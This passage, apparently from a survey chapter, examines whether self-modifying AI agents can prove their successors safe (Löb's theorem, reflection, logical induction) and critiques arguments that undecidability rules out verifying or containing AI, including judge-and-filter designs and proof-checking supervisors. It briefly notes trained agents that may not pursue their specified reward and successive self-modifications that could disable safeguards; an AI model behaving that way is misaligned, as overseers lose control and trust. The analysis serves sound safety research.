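2. If T proves S, then S is true.
3. Therefore, if the successor opens the valve, S is true.

Line 2 is □S → S, which T proves only if it proves S. The successor opens the valve exactly when T proves S, so lines 2 and 3 are equivalent, and no other argument for line 3 can avoid this requirement. The parent can therefore approve the successor only if T proves S, and finding that proof is the task it was trying to delegate.

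If T does not prove S, the successor never opens the valve and is therefore safe. But T cannot prove that the valve stays closed either. An inconsistent T would prove every statement, including S, so a proof that the successor never opens the valve would also prove Con(T).

A more useful successor would have many possible actions, each with its own safety claim. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that the parent would then have to affirm in advance every judgement the successor might make. A machine that considers modifying its own code faces the same difficulty, since it cannot affirm even that its present reasoning is sound.

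The obstacle makes an agent reject successors that are in fact safe. The obstacle applies only to derivations the parent has not seen, because for any particular text, T proves "if this text is a derivation of S, then S". The successor could therefore send each derivation to the parent, which would check it and open the valve itself, but then the successor could never act alone.

### Limits on the length of proofs

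A successor that considers only derivations of up to N symbols is easier to approve. For each number N, T proves "if S has a derivation of at most N symbols, then S", much as it proves bounded consistency statements about itself. But the proof gets longer as N increases, and Löb's theorem is again an obstacle if the parent tries to approve all limits at once.

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited resources and used it to show how such programs can cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A program called DupocBot(k) cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent will cooperate, and defects otherwise.

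Two copies of DupocBot can cooperate even though each seems to be waiting for the other. If there is a short enough proof that they cooperate, both will find it and cooperate. A proof system can prove this conditional, which has the form □A → A, and the bounded theorem then yields a short proof that they do cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows that this works for every k above some threshold. One of Critch's assumptions was that the work of checking a proof inside the system grows linearly with the proof's length. The paper replaces this with a weaker polynomial bound, which it proves.

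Earlier programs that cooperated in this game tested whether the opponent's code was identical to their own, so a trivial difference could prevent cooperation. Critch's method depends much less on how the opponent's code is written.

### Keeping the checker fixed

The simplest way to avoid the Löbian obstacle is never to replace the proof checker. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) gives the example of an operating system that can replace itself with an updated version but must never overwrite a certain file. One could require a proof that each new version is safe until the next replacement, and compare the code to confirm that the part that checks proofs and installs updates has not changed.

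The designers then need to verify the checker only once. They must also accept the reflection principle for its logic, as anyone who relies on a theorem checked in Lean does for Lean's logic. The system itself never has to prove that principle, but the checker can never improve.

The proof assistant Milawa can replace its whole checker if the user proves that every theorem provable with the new checker's rules is also provable with the old one's. This claim compares the two systems without asserting that either is sound, so Löb's theorem does not rule out proving it. The new checker may be faster, but it cannot prove anything the old one could not.

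### Successors with weaker theories

A parent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. For example, Turing's sequence of theories starts with PA as T₀, and each Tₙ₊₁ adds Con(Tₙ) to Tₙ. Tₙ₊₁ proves that every Π1 theorem of Tₙ is true, so an agent that uses T₁₀ can approve one that uses T₉ to prove Π1 sentences. Many safety claims, such as "this program never overwrites the file", are Π1 sentences. For more complex claims, the agents can use Feferman's version, which adds reflection principles instead of consistency statements.

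After ten generations the agents reach PA and cannot continue this way. Each generation can also prove less than its parent, although a successor is usually meant to be more capable.

Infinite chains are possible too. *Paradoxes of rational agency* reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave two in which no theory falls below a strength chosen at the start. One can build such a chain with a trick like Kreisel's. Let Uₙ be PA plus the axiom "if k is the smallest number that codes a derivation of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₖ₋ₙ is consistent".

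If ZFC is consistent, there is no such k, and the axiom is true for every n. Each Uₙ proves Con(Uₙ₊₁) by cases. If k exists, Tₖ₋ₙ is consistent and proves the axiom of Uₙ₊₁. If k does not exist, ZFC is consistent and proves that axiom. The chain never ends, because k is a counter that PA cannot rule out and no generation reaches. But the agents' trust in their successors then depends on an axiom about a number that does not exist, and there seems to be no reason to adopt that axiom except to make the chain work.

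### Trust with a parameter

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's parametric approach leaves the number of remaining levels unspecified and calls it κ. An agent that reasons with κ levels trusts a successor that reasons with κ − 1. No agent learns the value of κ, so all of them can use the same rules. According to a participant in the discussion *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, such an agent can always tile, and its theory can prove this.

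Fallenstein and Kumar implemented a related method in HOL4. They built on Harrison's formal copy of HOL inside HOL, which has a model if an inaccessible cardinal exists. Their software takes a statement A and proves that A holds in the model exactly when it holds outside it. So if the copy proves A, A is true.

The copy's proof of A cannot itself assume that an inaccessible cardinal exists. To trust a proof that assumes n of these cardinals, one must assume n + 1, which again gives a countdown. Fallenstein and Kumar avoid a fixed starting point by using a variable t. In the operating system example, let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, together with any later versions it permits, behaves safely for t updates. Before installing v, the system requires a proof of this statement:

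For every t, if there are t inaccessible cardinals, one above another, then Safe(t, v).

Suppose the designers have verified everything in the first version, v₀, except its replacement mechanism. If v₀ accepts v on the basis of such a proof, the reflection principle requires one extra cardinal, so Safe(t, v) is true if there are t + 1 cardinals. Installing v counts as one more update, so v₀ is safe for t + 1 updates if there are t + 1 cardinals. The extra update matches the extra cardinal, so v₀ meets the condition it imposes on v, and v can approve its own successor in the same way.

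Someone must still assume that there are enough cardinals for every t, which is somewhat stronger than the assumption behind Lean's logic. Fallenstein and Kumar note that a Mahlo cardinal, which is much larger, would be more than enough, and that set theorists often assume one. This approach seems to be the best of these solutions for a system that acts only on proofs, because successive versions do not have to get weaker and logicians have studied the extra assumption for its own sake.

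Building the software was harder than expected from the theory. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that the main difficulty came from a feature of HOL that lets one definition apply to many types.

### Probabilities in place of truth

If T could define truth for its own sentences and prove its own theorems true, it would have a reflection principle. Tarski showed that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot define truth in this way. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found what MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls a "loophole" in his theorem. They assign a probability P(A) to every sentence A, including sentences about P itself, and impose this condition for all rational numbers a and b:

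If a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1.

If a sentence G is equivalent to "P(G) < 0.5", then P(G) must be exactly 0.5. If P(G) were below 0.5, P would assign "P(G) < 0.5" probability 1, so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were above 0.5, P would assign that sentence probability 0, so P(G) would be 0. The value 0.5 causes no contradiction, because the condition covers only ranges of values and P need not assign probability 1 to "P(G) = 0.5".

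Christiano and his co-authors proved that such a P exists, but no program can compute it. P gives every theorem of T probability 1 and every refutable sentence probability 0. A program that assigned probabilities this way would make it possible to construct a complete, consistent extension of PA with recognisable axioms, which the first incompleteness theorem rules out.

### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) described an algorithm that computes probabilities for mathematical sentences and improves them over time. On day n it assigns each sentence A a probability Pₙ(A), while another program gradually lists the theorems of T. One can think of Pₙ(A) as the price of a share that pays $1 if A is true. The prices must prevent any trader with an efficiently computable strategy from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.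 The algorithm simulates such traders and sets prices at which they can gain almost nothing.

Any algorithm that meets this criterion is called a logical inductor. If T is consistent, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability

Pₙ("T has no derivation of 0 = 1 with f(n) or fewer symbols")

approaches 1 as n increases. A logical inductor that receives only the theorems of PA also comes to expect the same of ZFC, if ZFC is consistent. An algorithm that assumed every theory was consistent until it found a contradiction would do as well on both counts. But a logical inductor also learns to recognise inconsistent theories. Given an efficiently computable list of them, it assigns the nth theory a probability of consistency that approaches 0 by day n, even if the shortest contradictions are extremely long.

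The probability of the full sentence Con(T) does not approach 1. If it did, shares in ¬Con(T) would become almost worthless, and a trader with $1 could buy one share when the price fell below 50 cents, another when it fell below 25 cents, and so on. If T is consistent, it never refutes ¬Con(T), so T never rules out that each of these shares will pay $1. The trader's possible profits would have no limit, which the criterion forbids.

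Logical inductors also have a probabilistic version of the trust that Löb's theorem rules out for T. Roughly, the probability that a logical inductor assigns to A on day n, conditional on its later assigning A a probability above 0.95, is at least about 0.95.

The word "about" is needed because an exact rule of self-trust would fail. Let A be a sentence equivalent to "my probability for A on the later day will be below 0.5". Given that the later probability is 0.5 or more, A is certainly false. The theorem avoids this by replacing the sharp threshold with a condition that takes effect gradually around it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes this as giving the algorithm only limited-precision access to its later beliefs.

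These results describe what happens in the long run. The sequence would still satisfy the criterion if every probability on day 23 were changed to 0, so the theorems guarantee nothing about any particular day, including one on which a system makes an irreversible decision. The self-trust theorem also covers only later probabilities from the same algorithm, whereas the parent in the tank example would build a different program. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm as impractical, and it does not choose actions.

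### Systems that do not act on proofs

Most AI systems act without waiting for a proof. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objected that the field's recent successes had come from abandoning logic for statistical learning. It added that an agent's proofs about its environment depend on assumed probabilities, such as the probability that its observations and memories are reliable. Such proofs are therefore no more reliable than statistical calculations, although proofs in pure mathematics lack this weakness.

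Research on self-improvement has also moved from proofs toward testing. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change increases its expected utility. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) point out that with a sound proof system, such a rule never accepts a bad change but misses infinitely many good ones. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues study coding agents that edit their own code. Their method uses results on programming benchmarks, not proofs, to choose which agents to develop further.

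Löb's theorem does not prevent this kind of self-improvement, because nobody has to prove from axioms that the successor is reliable. Even systems that write proofs usually avoid the obstacle. An AI agent that writes Lean proofs, for example, has them checked by a kernel that people have decided to trust. The obstacle would arise if the agent had to replace that kernel and could accept a new one only after proving in the old kernel that the new one's theorems are true.

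The objection is therefore right that the Löbian obstacle affects only a special kind of agent, but trained systems still need some justification for trusting their successors. Small risks add up over many changes. If each change independently has a one-in-a-million chance of disabling a safeguard, the chance that at least one of a million changes does so is about 63%. Tests could hardly establish that the risk per change is that low. A proof could rule out some kinds of failure altogether if its assumptions about the system and its environment are correct.

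Some recent theoretical work accepts approximate trust. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) gives up exact self-verification and requires only that a system can approximately trust its successor over a limited period. The research note *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* considers agents that maximise expected utility but cannot perfectly predict which action their later selves will judge best. It finds that errors in this prediction carry over to the final result without being amplified. But an agent can tile only if the error shrinks towards zero as the agent learns, across all the self-modifications it might make.

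Little evidence yet exists on whether trained systems meet such conditions. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites experiments in which alignment-related behaviour changed over a short series of updates, and others in which automated measures of success became less valid as the systems developed. It lists as an open question what happens over longer series, when a language model also revises the procedure that produces and selects the updates.

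## Undecidable program properties and theorems said to rule out safe AI

Some researchers argue that computability theory, the study of what algorithms can and cannot do, makes it impossible to prove an advanced AI system safe. Their arguments start from Turing's theorem about the halting problem, which is closely related to Gödel's theorems but easier to prove.

### The halting problem

A program halts on an input if it eventually stops. The halting problem is the infinite family of questions "Does program p halt on input x?", one for each p and x. If p halts on x, running it will show this. But a program still running after a billion steps might stop at the next step or never stop. In 1936 Turing proved that no algorithm answers all of these questions correctly.

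Suppose that a program H did so, always stopping with the output "halts" or "runs forever". We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program p as its input and does the following:

1. Use H to find out whether p halts when its input is p's own text.
2. If H outputs "halts", loop forever.
3. If H outputs "runs forever", stop.

When D runs on its own text, it either halts or runs forever. If D halts, H outputs "halts", so D runs forever. If D runs forever, H outputs "runs forever", so D halts. Both cases are contradictory, so H cannot exist. Computers have checked this theorem too. *Mechanizing Undecidable Properties of Rewriting Systems using the Rocq Prover* (Dudenhefner, 2026) presents a version for Turing machines in Rocq.

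### From halting to incompleteness

The first incompleteness theorem follows quickly from the undecidability of the halting problem. Let T be a consistent formal system that contains Q. The sentence "program p never halts on input x" is Π1, so T proves it only if it is true. Suppose T proved every true sentence of this form. Then we could decide whether any p halts on any x by running p on x while searching the derivations in T, because either p would halt or we would find a proof that it never does. No algorithm can decide this in every case, so some program never halts on some input even though T does not prove it.

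defuse.ca's *A Simple Proof of Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem Using Turing Machines* (2024) derives the second theorem in a similar way. Let M be a program that searches for a proof in T that M itself never halts, and stops if it finds one. If M halts, T proves that M never halts. But T also proves that M halts, because it can reproduce the finite run, so T is inconsistent. T can carry out this argument itself, so it proves "if T is consistent, then M never halts". If T also proved Con(T), it would prove that M never halts. M would find that proof and halt, so T would be inconsistent.

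For a theory like ZFC, in which texts and programs are easy to describe, this proof avoids most of the work of coding formulas as numbers. It does not avoid the hardest derivability condition, D3. For T to carry out the argument, it must prove "if M halts, then T proves that M halts", and D3 requires the same kind of fact about Σ1 sentences.

### A small machine that ZFC cannot settle

A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer. It reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one square at a time, and is always in one of a fixed number of states. Its program is a table that lists, for each combination of state and symbol, what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. A machine with 215 states and two symbols has a table of only 430 entries.

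One can build a Turing machine that searches through the derivations of ZFC and halts only if it finds one that ends in 0 = 1. The statement that this machine runs forever is equivalent to Con(ZFC), so if ZFC is consistent, the machine runs forever but ZFC cannot prove that it does.

*A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) gave the first explicit machine of this kind, with 7,910 states. It tests a statement about graphs instead of searching directly for a contradiction. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the machine relies on a theorem of Harvey Friedman's that has no published proof. Stefan O'Rear soon built a 748-state machine that does search for a contradiction, and Andrew Wade had reached 432 states by August 2025. Between 11 and 21 October 2026, the record fell four times, to 335, 254, 230 and 215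 states. ChatGPT helped find two of these machines, and Claude helped write Rocq proofs for the last three. Vladimir Reshetnikov's 215-state machine still held the record at the end of October.

The recent machines search through derivations in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. Leaving out the axiom makes no difference, because if ZFC proves that a machine runs forever, ZF proves it too.

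A stronger theory can prove some statements that ZFC cannot. For example, ZFC plus the axiom that an inaccessible cardinal exists proves Con(ZFC), so it also proves that the 215-state machine runs forever.

It can also be hard to determine whether much smaller machines halt. Let S(n) be the largest number of steps that any two-symbol machine with n states takes before halting when it starts on a blank tape. Briggs, Deka and colleagues (2025) proved in Rocq that S(5) is 47,176,870. Their proof determines whether each of 181,385,789 five-state machines halts. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove the value of S(215), because anyone who knew that value could find out whether ZFC is consistent by running the 215-state machine for that many steps and seeing whether it halts.

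The smallest machine that ZFC cannot settle therefore has between 6 and 215 states. In a 2020 survey, Aaronson conjectured that 20 states are enough. Researchers are now working through the six-state machines. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) reports that the number settled rose noticeably in September 2026, largely because of AI solvers. *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026) reports that a system based on Google's Gemini found rules describing how 11 other six-state machines behave, and proved them in Lean. The rules resemble the one in the Collatz conjecture, and nobody yet knows whether these machines halt.

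Turing's theorem implies that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts, but it does not rule out verifying any particular program. Mathematicians have settled all 181 million cases of the halting problem posed by five-state Turing machines, using a collection of methods and, for some machines, individual proofs.

### Rice's theorem

Many questions about programs are as hard as the halting problem. Suppose a company wants a checker that reads the code of any program and determines whether the program ever outputs HARM, which stands for some dangerous command. If the checker were always right, we could use it to solve the halting problem. Given a program p and an input x, write a new program W that does the following, whatever its own input is:

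1. Run p on x, and discard anything p outputs.
2. Output HARM.

If p halts on x, W reaches the second line and outputs HARM. If p runs forever, W never outputs anything. We could therefore use the checker's verdict on W to decide whether p halts on x, without running W. No algorithm can do this for every p and x, so no such checker exists.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved more generally that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given property, if the property depends only on what a program outputs for each input and some programs have it while others lack it. To see why, suppose a program that never outputs anything has the property, as it does if the property is "never outputs HARM", and let r be a program that lacks it. For any program p and input x, we can build a program that first runs p on x and then behaves like r. This new program has the property if p runs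 forever on x and lacks it if p halts, so an algorithm for deciding the property would solve the halting problem. If the silent program lacks the property, we choose an r that has it, and the new program then has the property only if p halts.

Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than 1,000 lines. It also does not cover whether a program stops within a million steps on a given input, which we can find out by running it for that many steps.

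Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, used a reduction of this kind to argue that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary AI system would harm people. This is correct if the system could be any program. But the claim in their title follows only if containing an AI system requires such an algorithm, and a guard program that blocks any program it cannot verify as safe does not need one.

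*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) goes further and concludes from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that any sufficiently powerful AI model will behave unpredictably. This does not follow either, because many programs in an undecidable family are easy to predict.

### How verifiers avoid the problem

People verify programs every day despite Rice's theorem. They restrict which programs they accept, let the checker return "unknown", or require each program to come with a proof.

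Safety can be undecidable even for programs that always halt. If a programming language allows only loops whose number of rounds is known before they start, every program in it halts. But for any program p and input x, such a language can express a program that takes a number n, runs p on x for n steps, and outputs HARM if p has halted by then. This program outputs HARM for some n exactly when p halts on x, so a general method for deciding whether such programs are safe would solve the halting problem. Making safety decidable therefore requires further restrictions, for example limits on both memory and input size. A traffic-light controller with a few hundred possible states is easy to check completely.

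A checker that can answer "unknown" can work on programs in any language. It is sound if it never passes a harmful program, and complete if it passes every harmless one. Consider a checker that tracks only the range of values each expression can have. If x is between 0 and 10, then x + 5 is between 5 and 15, so the checker can confirm that the instruction "if x + 5 > 20, output HARM" never outputs HARM. For x − x, it subtracts the range 0 to 10 from itself and gets −10 to 10. It therefore answers "unknown" about the instruction "if x − x > 5, output HARM", even though x − x is always 0.

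We can add a rule for x − x, but any sound checker that always stops will still fail in this way on infinitely many programs. If it failed on only finitely many, we could add the right answers for those programs and get a perfect checker, which Rice's theorem rules out.

How often a checker must abstain depends on what people use it to check. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a certificate about embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The certificate is valid whenever a certain inequality holds. In tests, the inequality held for 20–30% of short adversarial queries and 98–100% of long paragraphs.

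In proof-carrying code, the programmer must supply a proof that the program is safe. The programmer does the hard work of finding the proof, and the user only has to check it, which is a mechanical task that always ends. The incompleteness theorem implies that some harmless programs have no such proof in the chosen system, so the user will reject them. Some of these proofs also depend on declared assumptions beyond the axioms, about cryptography or about the judgements of models and people.

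All three methods reject some harmless programs. This is often acceptable, because a developer whose program is hard to verify can write a different one that does the same job.

### Systems that halt by design

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) draw a similar conclusion about AI. They use Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary AI system always behaves acceptably. They therefore propose building systems from components with proven properties and ensuring that the systems always halt. They assume a "judge", a program that determines whether a given output is acceptable for a given input.

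Many neural networks perform a fixed amount of calculation on an input of fixed size, so they always halt. In principle, one could run such a network on every possible input and apply the judge to each output. But a message of 100 characters, at 8 bits each, has 2^800 possible values, or about 7 × 10^240, which is too many to test in practice.

Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter. The judge checks each output as the network produces it, and the system replaces any output that fails with a default one that passes. The complete system then never produces an output the judge would reject, whatever the network outputs, so the only thing anyone has to verify about the network is that it halts.

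This guarantee is real, but it depends on the quality of the judge, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty. The guarantee also requires an acceptable default for every input, and for an aircraft's controller, for example, doing nothing may be as dangerous as doing the wrong thing. A judge that checks one output at a time can miss a series of actions that each look harmless but together cause harm.

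An AI agent that calls a language model in a loop might never halt, even though each call does. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that guarantees halting by stopping the agent after a fixed number of steps. They also propose a reward that decreases over time, so that stopping eventually becomes better for the agent. This reward does not guarantee halting, because a trained agent may not pursue the reward its designers specified, which is the problem the proposal was meant to solve.

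Melo and colleagues also write that guaranteed halting makes a system's other properties decidable. This is true if the inputs have a fixed size, as in their neural network example, but not if they can be arbitrarily long. For example, a program that takes a number n, runs p for n steps, and does something unsafe if p has halted by then will always halt itself, but deciding whether it is safe for every n is as hard as deciding whether p halts.

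### Can an AI system be safe, trusted and as capable as people?

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no AI system can have three properties at once. They define them as follows:

- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim. It may always answer "don't know".
- A system is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- A system is an AGI (artificial general intelligence) if it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. For a system that uses randomness, any chance above zero is enough.

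The main example is a system A that reads a program and answers "well-behaved", "not well-behaved" or "don't know", where "well-behaved" means that the program halts on every input. In the simplest case, A always halts and uses no randomness. Let K be the program that runs A on K's own text, loops forever if A answers "well-behaved", and otherwise halts.

If A output "well-behaved", K would loop forever and A would be wrong. So if A is safe, it does not output "well-behaved", and K stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow this argument and conclude that K is well-behaved. A cannot give that answer, so by the definition it is not an AGI.

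The full proof also covers systems that use randomness or sometimes fail to stop. It replaces K with a program that takes another program p and a record of a run of A on p. If the record is genuine and ends in "well-behaved", the new program runs p on the same two inputs and changes the result. Otherwise it stops. If A is safe, the new program always halts, because it runs only programs that A has correctly classified as well-behaved. But if some run of A classified the new program itself as well-behaved, the new program would call itself forever when given its own text and the record of that run, so A would have been wrong.

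The theorem is correct for these definitions, but it shows less than the names suggest. The people's proof depends on the premise that A is safe. A could also work out that K halts if A is safe, but it cannot output "well-behaved" as its official answer, because K is built to make that answer false. Suppose a similar program asks a particular mathematician whether it is well-behaved, loops forever if she says yes, and otherwise stops. If she never makes a false claim, she cannot say yes. Her colleagues can say yes if they trust her, and so could an AI system that trusts her.

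The theorem therefore doesn't show that people can do something machines can't. Any system that answers such questions has at least one that it cannot answer correctly but others can. An AGI in this sense must solve every problem that any human can, so failing one artificial question disqualifies it. Panigrahy and Sharan correctly point out that an improved version of A could handle K but a new program would then defeat the improved version, though that program would be just as artificial.

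In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2026) revise the result, replacing "safe" with "accurate" and "AGI" with "human-level reasoning system", and defining trust relative to a particular group of people. The new title describes the theorem better. Under the original definition of "safe", a system that always answers "don't know" is safe, and so is one that gives accurate instructions for making a poison. The proof does not rule out a capable AI system that is harmless.

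The revised version adds a result about harm, based on Rice's theorem. Suppose A checks whether programs ever enter a harmful state, always stops, and never enters a harmful state itself. A program can run A on its own text, enter a harmful state if A outputs "harmless", and otherwise stop. If A is accurate, this program is harmless and A cannot certify it. So an accurate checker must sometimes fail to certify a harmless program, which is already true of every sound checker that always stops.

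Limiting the running time does not remove the problem. For any time limit t and a system A, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that runs A on the program's own text and stops as soon as A answers that the program will not halt within t steps. If A gave this answer early, the program would halt within t steps and A would be wrong. So if A is accurate, the program does not halt within t steps, and there is a short proof of this, but A needs almost t steps to reach the answer.

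They also consider systems that estimate probabilities. A's estimate is the probability that it outputs "halts", which must be within 0.25 of the true probability that the program halts, unless A always abstains on that program. If A always stops, it must always abstain on some program that halts with probability at least 0.99. But this requires the estimate to be close for every program, whereas calibration usually means that, of the events a forecaster gives a probability of 70%, for example, about 70% happen. A forecaster can be calibrated in this sense and still be badly wrong about one artificial program.

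Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result concerns the worst case and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They suggest that once AI systems are in general use, programs that query an AI system about themselves may not be far-fetched. That seems right, but a developer can usually avoid writing a program that does the opposite of whatever its verifier concludes.

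### The Lucas-Penrose argument

Lucas's argument that minds are not machines, which Penrose revived in his 1989 book *The Emperor's New Mind*, also relies on a sentence that people can supposedly judge better than the machine. Step by step, it runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a machine can produce exactly the mathematical truths that some person can know.
2. The machine's output is the set of theorems of a formal system T.
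3. If T is consistent, it does not prove its Gödel sentence G.
4. The person can see that G is true.
5. The person therefore knows something the machine cannot produce, contrary to the first line.

The fourth line is the weak point. Putnam replied that the person must first know that T is consistent. This is no obstacle for PA, which most mathematicians accept is consistent. But a system that captured everything a person could ever know about mathematics would be enormously complicated, and the person might not recognise it as a description of their own reasoning, let alone be able to establish that it is consistent. People also make mistakes and contradict themselves, so the system may not be consistent.

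Gödel drew a weaker conclusion in his 1951 lecture. He argued that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are questions about whole numbers that people can never settle. The incompleteness theorems do not show which is true.

Panigrahy and Sharan avoid the objection to Lucas by defining "trusted" to mean that people assume A is accurate, so those people do not have to establish it. This makes the theorem valid, but the assumption can be false. If A is not accurate and outputs "well-behaved" for K, then K loops forever, and the people who trusted A will have "proved" that K halts. They have a real advantage over A only if their trust is justified, and the theorem does not show how they could know that it is. Panigrahy and Sharan say they do not mean to show that human reasoning is superior to AI in general.

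### Trakhtenbrot's theorem and finite computers

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that we can't escape Rice's theorem by checking all the possible states of a real computer, even though its memory is finite. His first theorem is that no universal procedure can certify the safety of a highly expressive AGI infallibly, completely and tractably. He relies on Rice's and Gödel's theorems for unlimited inputs. For finite systems, he uses a theorem that the Soviet mathematician Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950.

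A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with some relations between them, such as a group of people and the relation "is a parent of". Trakhtenbrot's theorem states that no algorithm can list exactly the sentences of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. The proof again uses halting. For any Turing machine M, one can write a sentence that describes a complete run of M, stating that the moments of time are in order, the tape starts out in the right condition, each step follows M's table, and M reaches its halting state. This sentence is true in some finite structure if M halts, and in none if M runs forever.

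The negation of the sentence is therefore true in every finite structure exactly when M never halts. If an algorithm could list all the sentences that are true in every finite structure, we could solve the halting problem by running M while watching the list for this negation.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that nobody can certify safety across all finite hardware configurations. The theorem concerns structures of every finite size, with no upper limit. He acknowledges that the question is decidable for any one finite structure, but replies that a self-modifying system might move to a different configuration. This reply works only if the system can grow without limit. If its designers fix a maximum amount of memory, the system and its successors can reach only finitely many configurations within that limit.

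For finite systems, the real obstacle is the amount of computation that checking requires. A device with only 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10^90 possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Gumbau Mezquita makes this precise using PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Some safety questions about a fixed finite system are at least as hard as anything in this class. He assumes, as most computer scientists do, that some problems in PSPACE cannot be solved in polynomial time. He concludes that some safety questions have no sub-exponential method, but this does not follow, because the assumption excludes only polynomial-time methods and some growth rates lie between polynomial and exponential.

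These are also worst-case results. People verified the seL4 operating system kernel by reasoning about its structure, even though it has far too many possible states to check one by one. Gumbau Mezquita similarly argues from Gödel's theorem that some true safety claims have no proof in a given formal system. He gives no reason to think that the claim that a particular AI system is safe would be one of them.

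### Systems that modify themselves

The second part of Gumbau Mezquita's paper concerns systems that rewrite their own code. He represents self-modification as an algorithm Φ that turns any program into its successor, and requires that what the successor computes depends only on what the original program computes. His theorem is that, under certain conditions on Φ and the safety property P, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it and its successor match with respect to P, meaning that both have it or both lack it.

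This applies Rice's theorem correctly, because whether a program and its successor agree about P depends only on what the original program computes. Gumbau Mezquita then infers that even if we know a system is safe now, no algorithm can determine whether it will be safe after the next modification.

That inference is invalid, as his own example shows. In the example, P is the property of halting on every input, and Φ turns every program into one that runs forever on every input except possibly 0. Every program that has P therefore loses it at the next step, so if we know that a system has P, we can always correctly predict that it will lose it. No algorithm can determine for every system whether it has P now, but the inference assumes that we already know this.

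For some other choices of Φ, the conclusion is true. Suppose that the successor, given a number n, runs the current version on every number up to n, loops forever if any output is 1, and otherwise stops. If the current version halts on every input, the successor does too exactly when the current version never outputs 1. No algorithm can determine in every case whether a program ever outputs 1, even for programs that are known to halt on every input. One such program takes n, runs p for n steps, and outputs 1 if p has output HARM by then and 0 otherwise.

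Self-modification can therefore make safety unpredictable, but it does not have to. A system can have a lasting certificate of safety while it keeps changing what it computes, although Gumbau Mezquita claims otherwise. Suppose that being safe means never outputting a negative number, and that each modification adds 1 to every output. A program that produces any output will then compute something new after every modification, but if it starts out safe it will remain safe forever, and the proof takes one line. A more useful example is Fallenstein and Kumar's operating system, which installs only updates that come with a suitable proof. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem may not apply if designers limit the permitted modifications, but he counts this as a loss of generality, which it is, though the loss may be small.

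He also proves that, for any verifier that checks a program's behaviour on a finite set of inputs, some sequence of programs behaves well on those inputs and badly on others. This is a sound warning about testing, but he extends it to all verifiers on the grounds that no algorithm can inspect infinitely many cases. A verifier can also read the program's code. If a program adds 1 to its input, we can tell from the code that it never outputs 0 when the input is positive, without running it on every number.

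His argument about supervision has a similar gap. He argues that only another AGI could adequately supervise an AGI, and that this supervisor would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. This may apply to a supervisor that has to work out by itself what an arbitrary system will do, but not to one that only checks proofs. HOL Light's small kernel never modifies itself and can check proofs about programs far more complicated than itself. The AGI would have to find the proofs, and the supervisor would reject any modification that came without one.

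## What can be proved about AI systems in practice

A supervisor that just checks proofs is useful only if someone can find proofs about real AI systems. Most of these systems are neural networks, which consist of many simple units joined by numerical weights. Training sets the weights, and nobody writes down what each one is for. But a trained network's calculation is completely explicit, so people can prove theorems about it.

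### Neural networks and decidability

Many networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results and a constant to get a total, x. It then outputs relu(x), which is the larger of x and 0.

Suppose we want to know whether a network's output can be negative when every input lies between 0 and 1. Call a unit "on" if its total is positive and "off" otherwise. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the output is a linear function of the inputs, and the inputs that produce the pattern are those that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities. Standard algorithms can determine whether any of those inputs gives a negative output. A network with n units has at most 2ⁿ patterns, so checking them one by one always answers the question.

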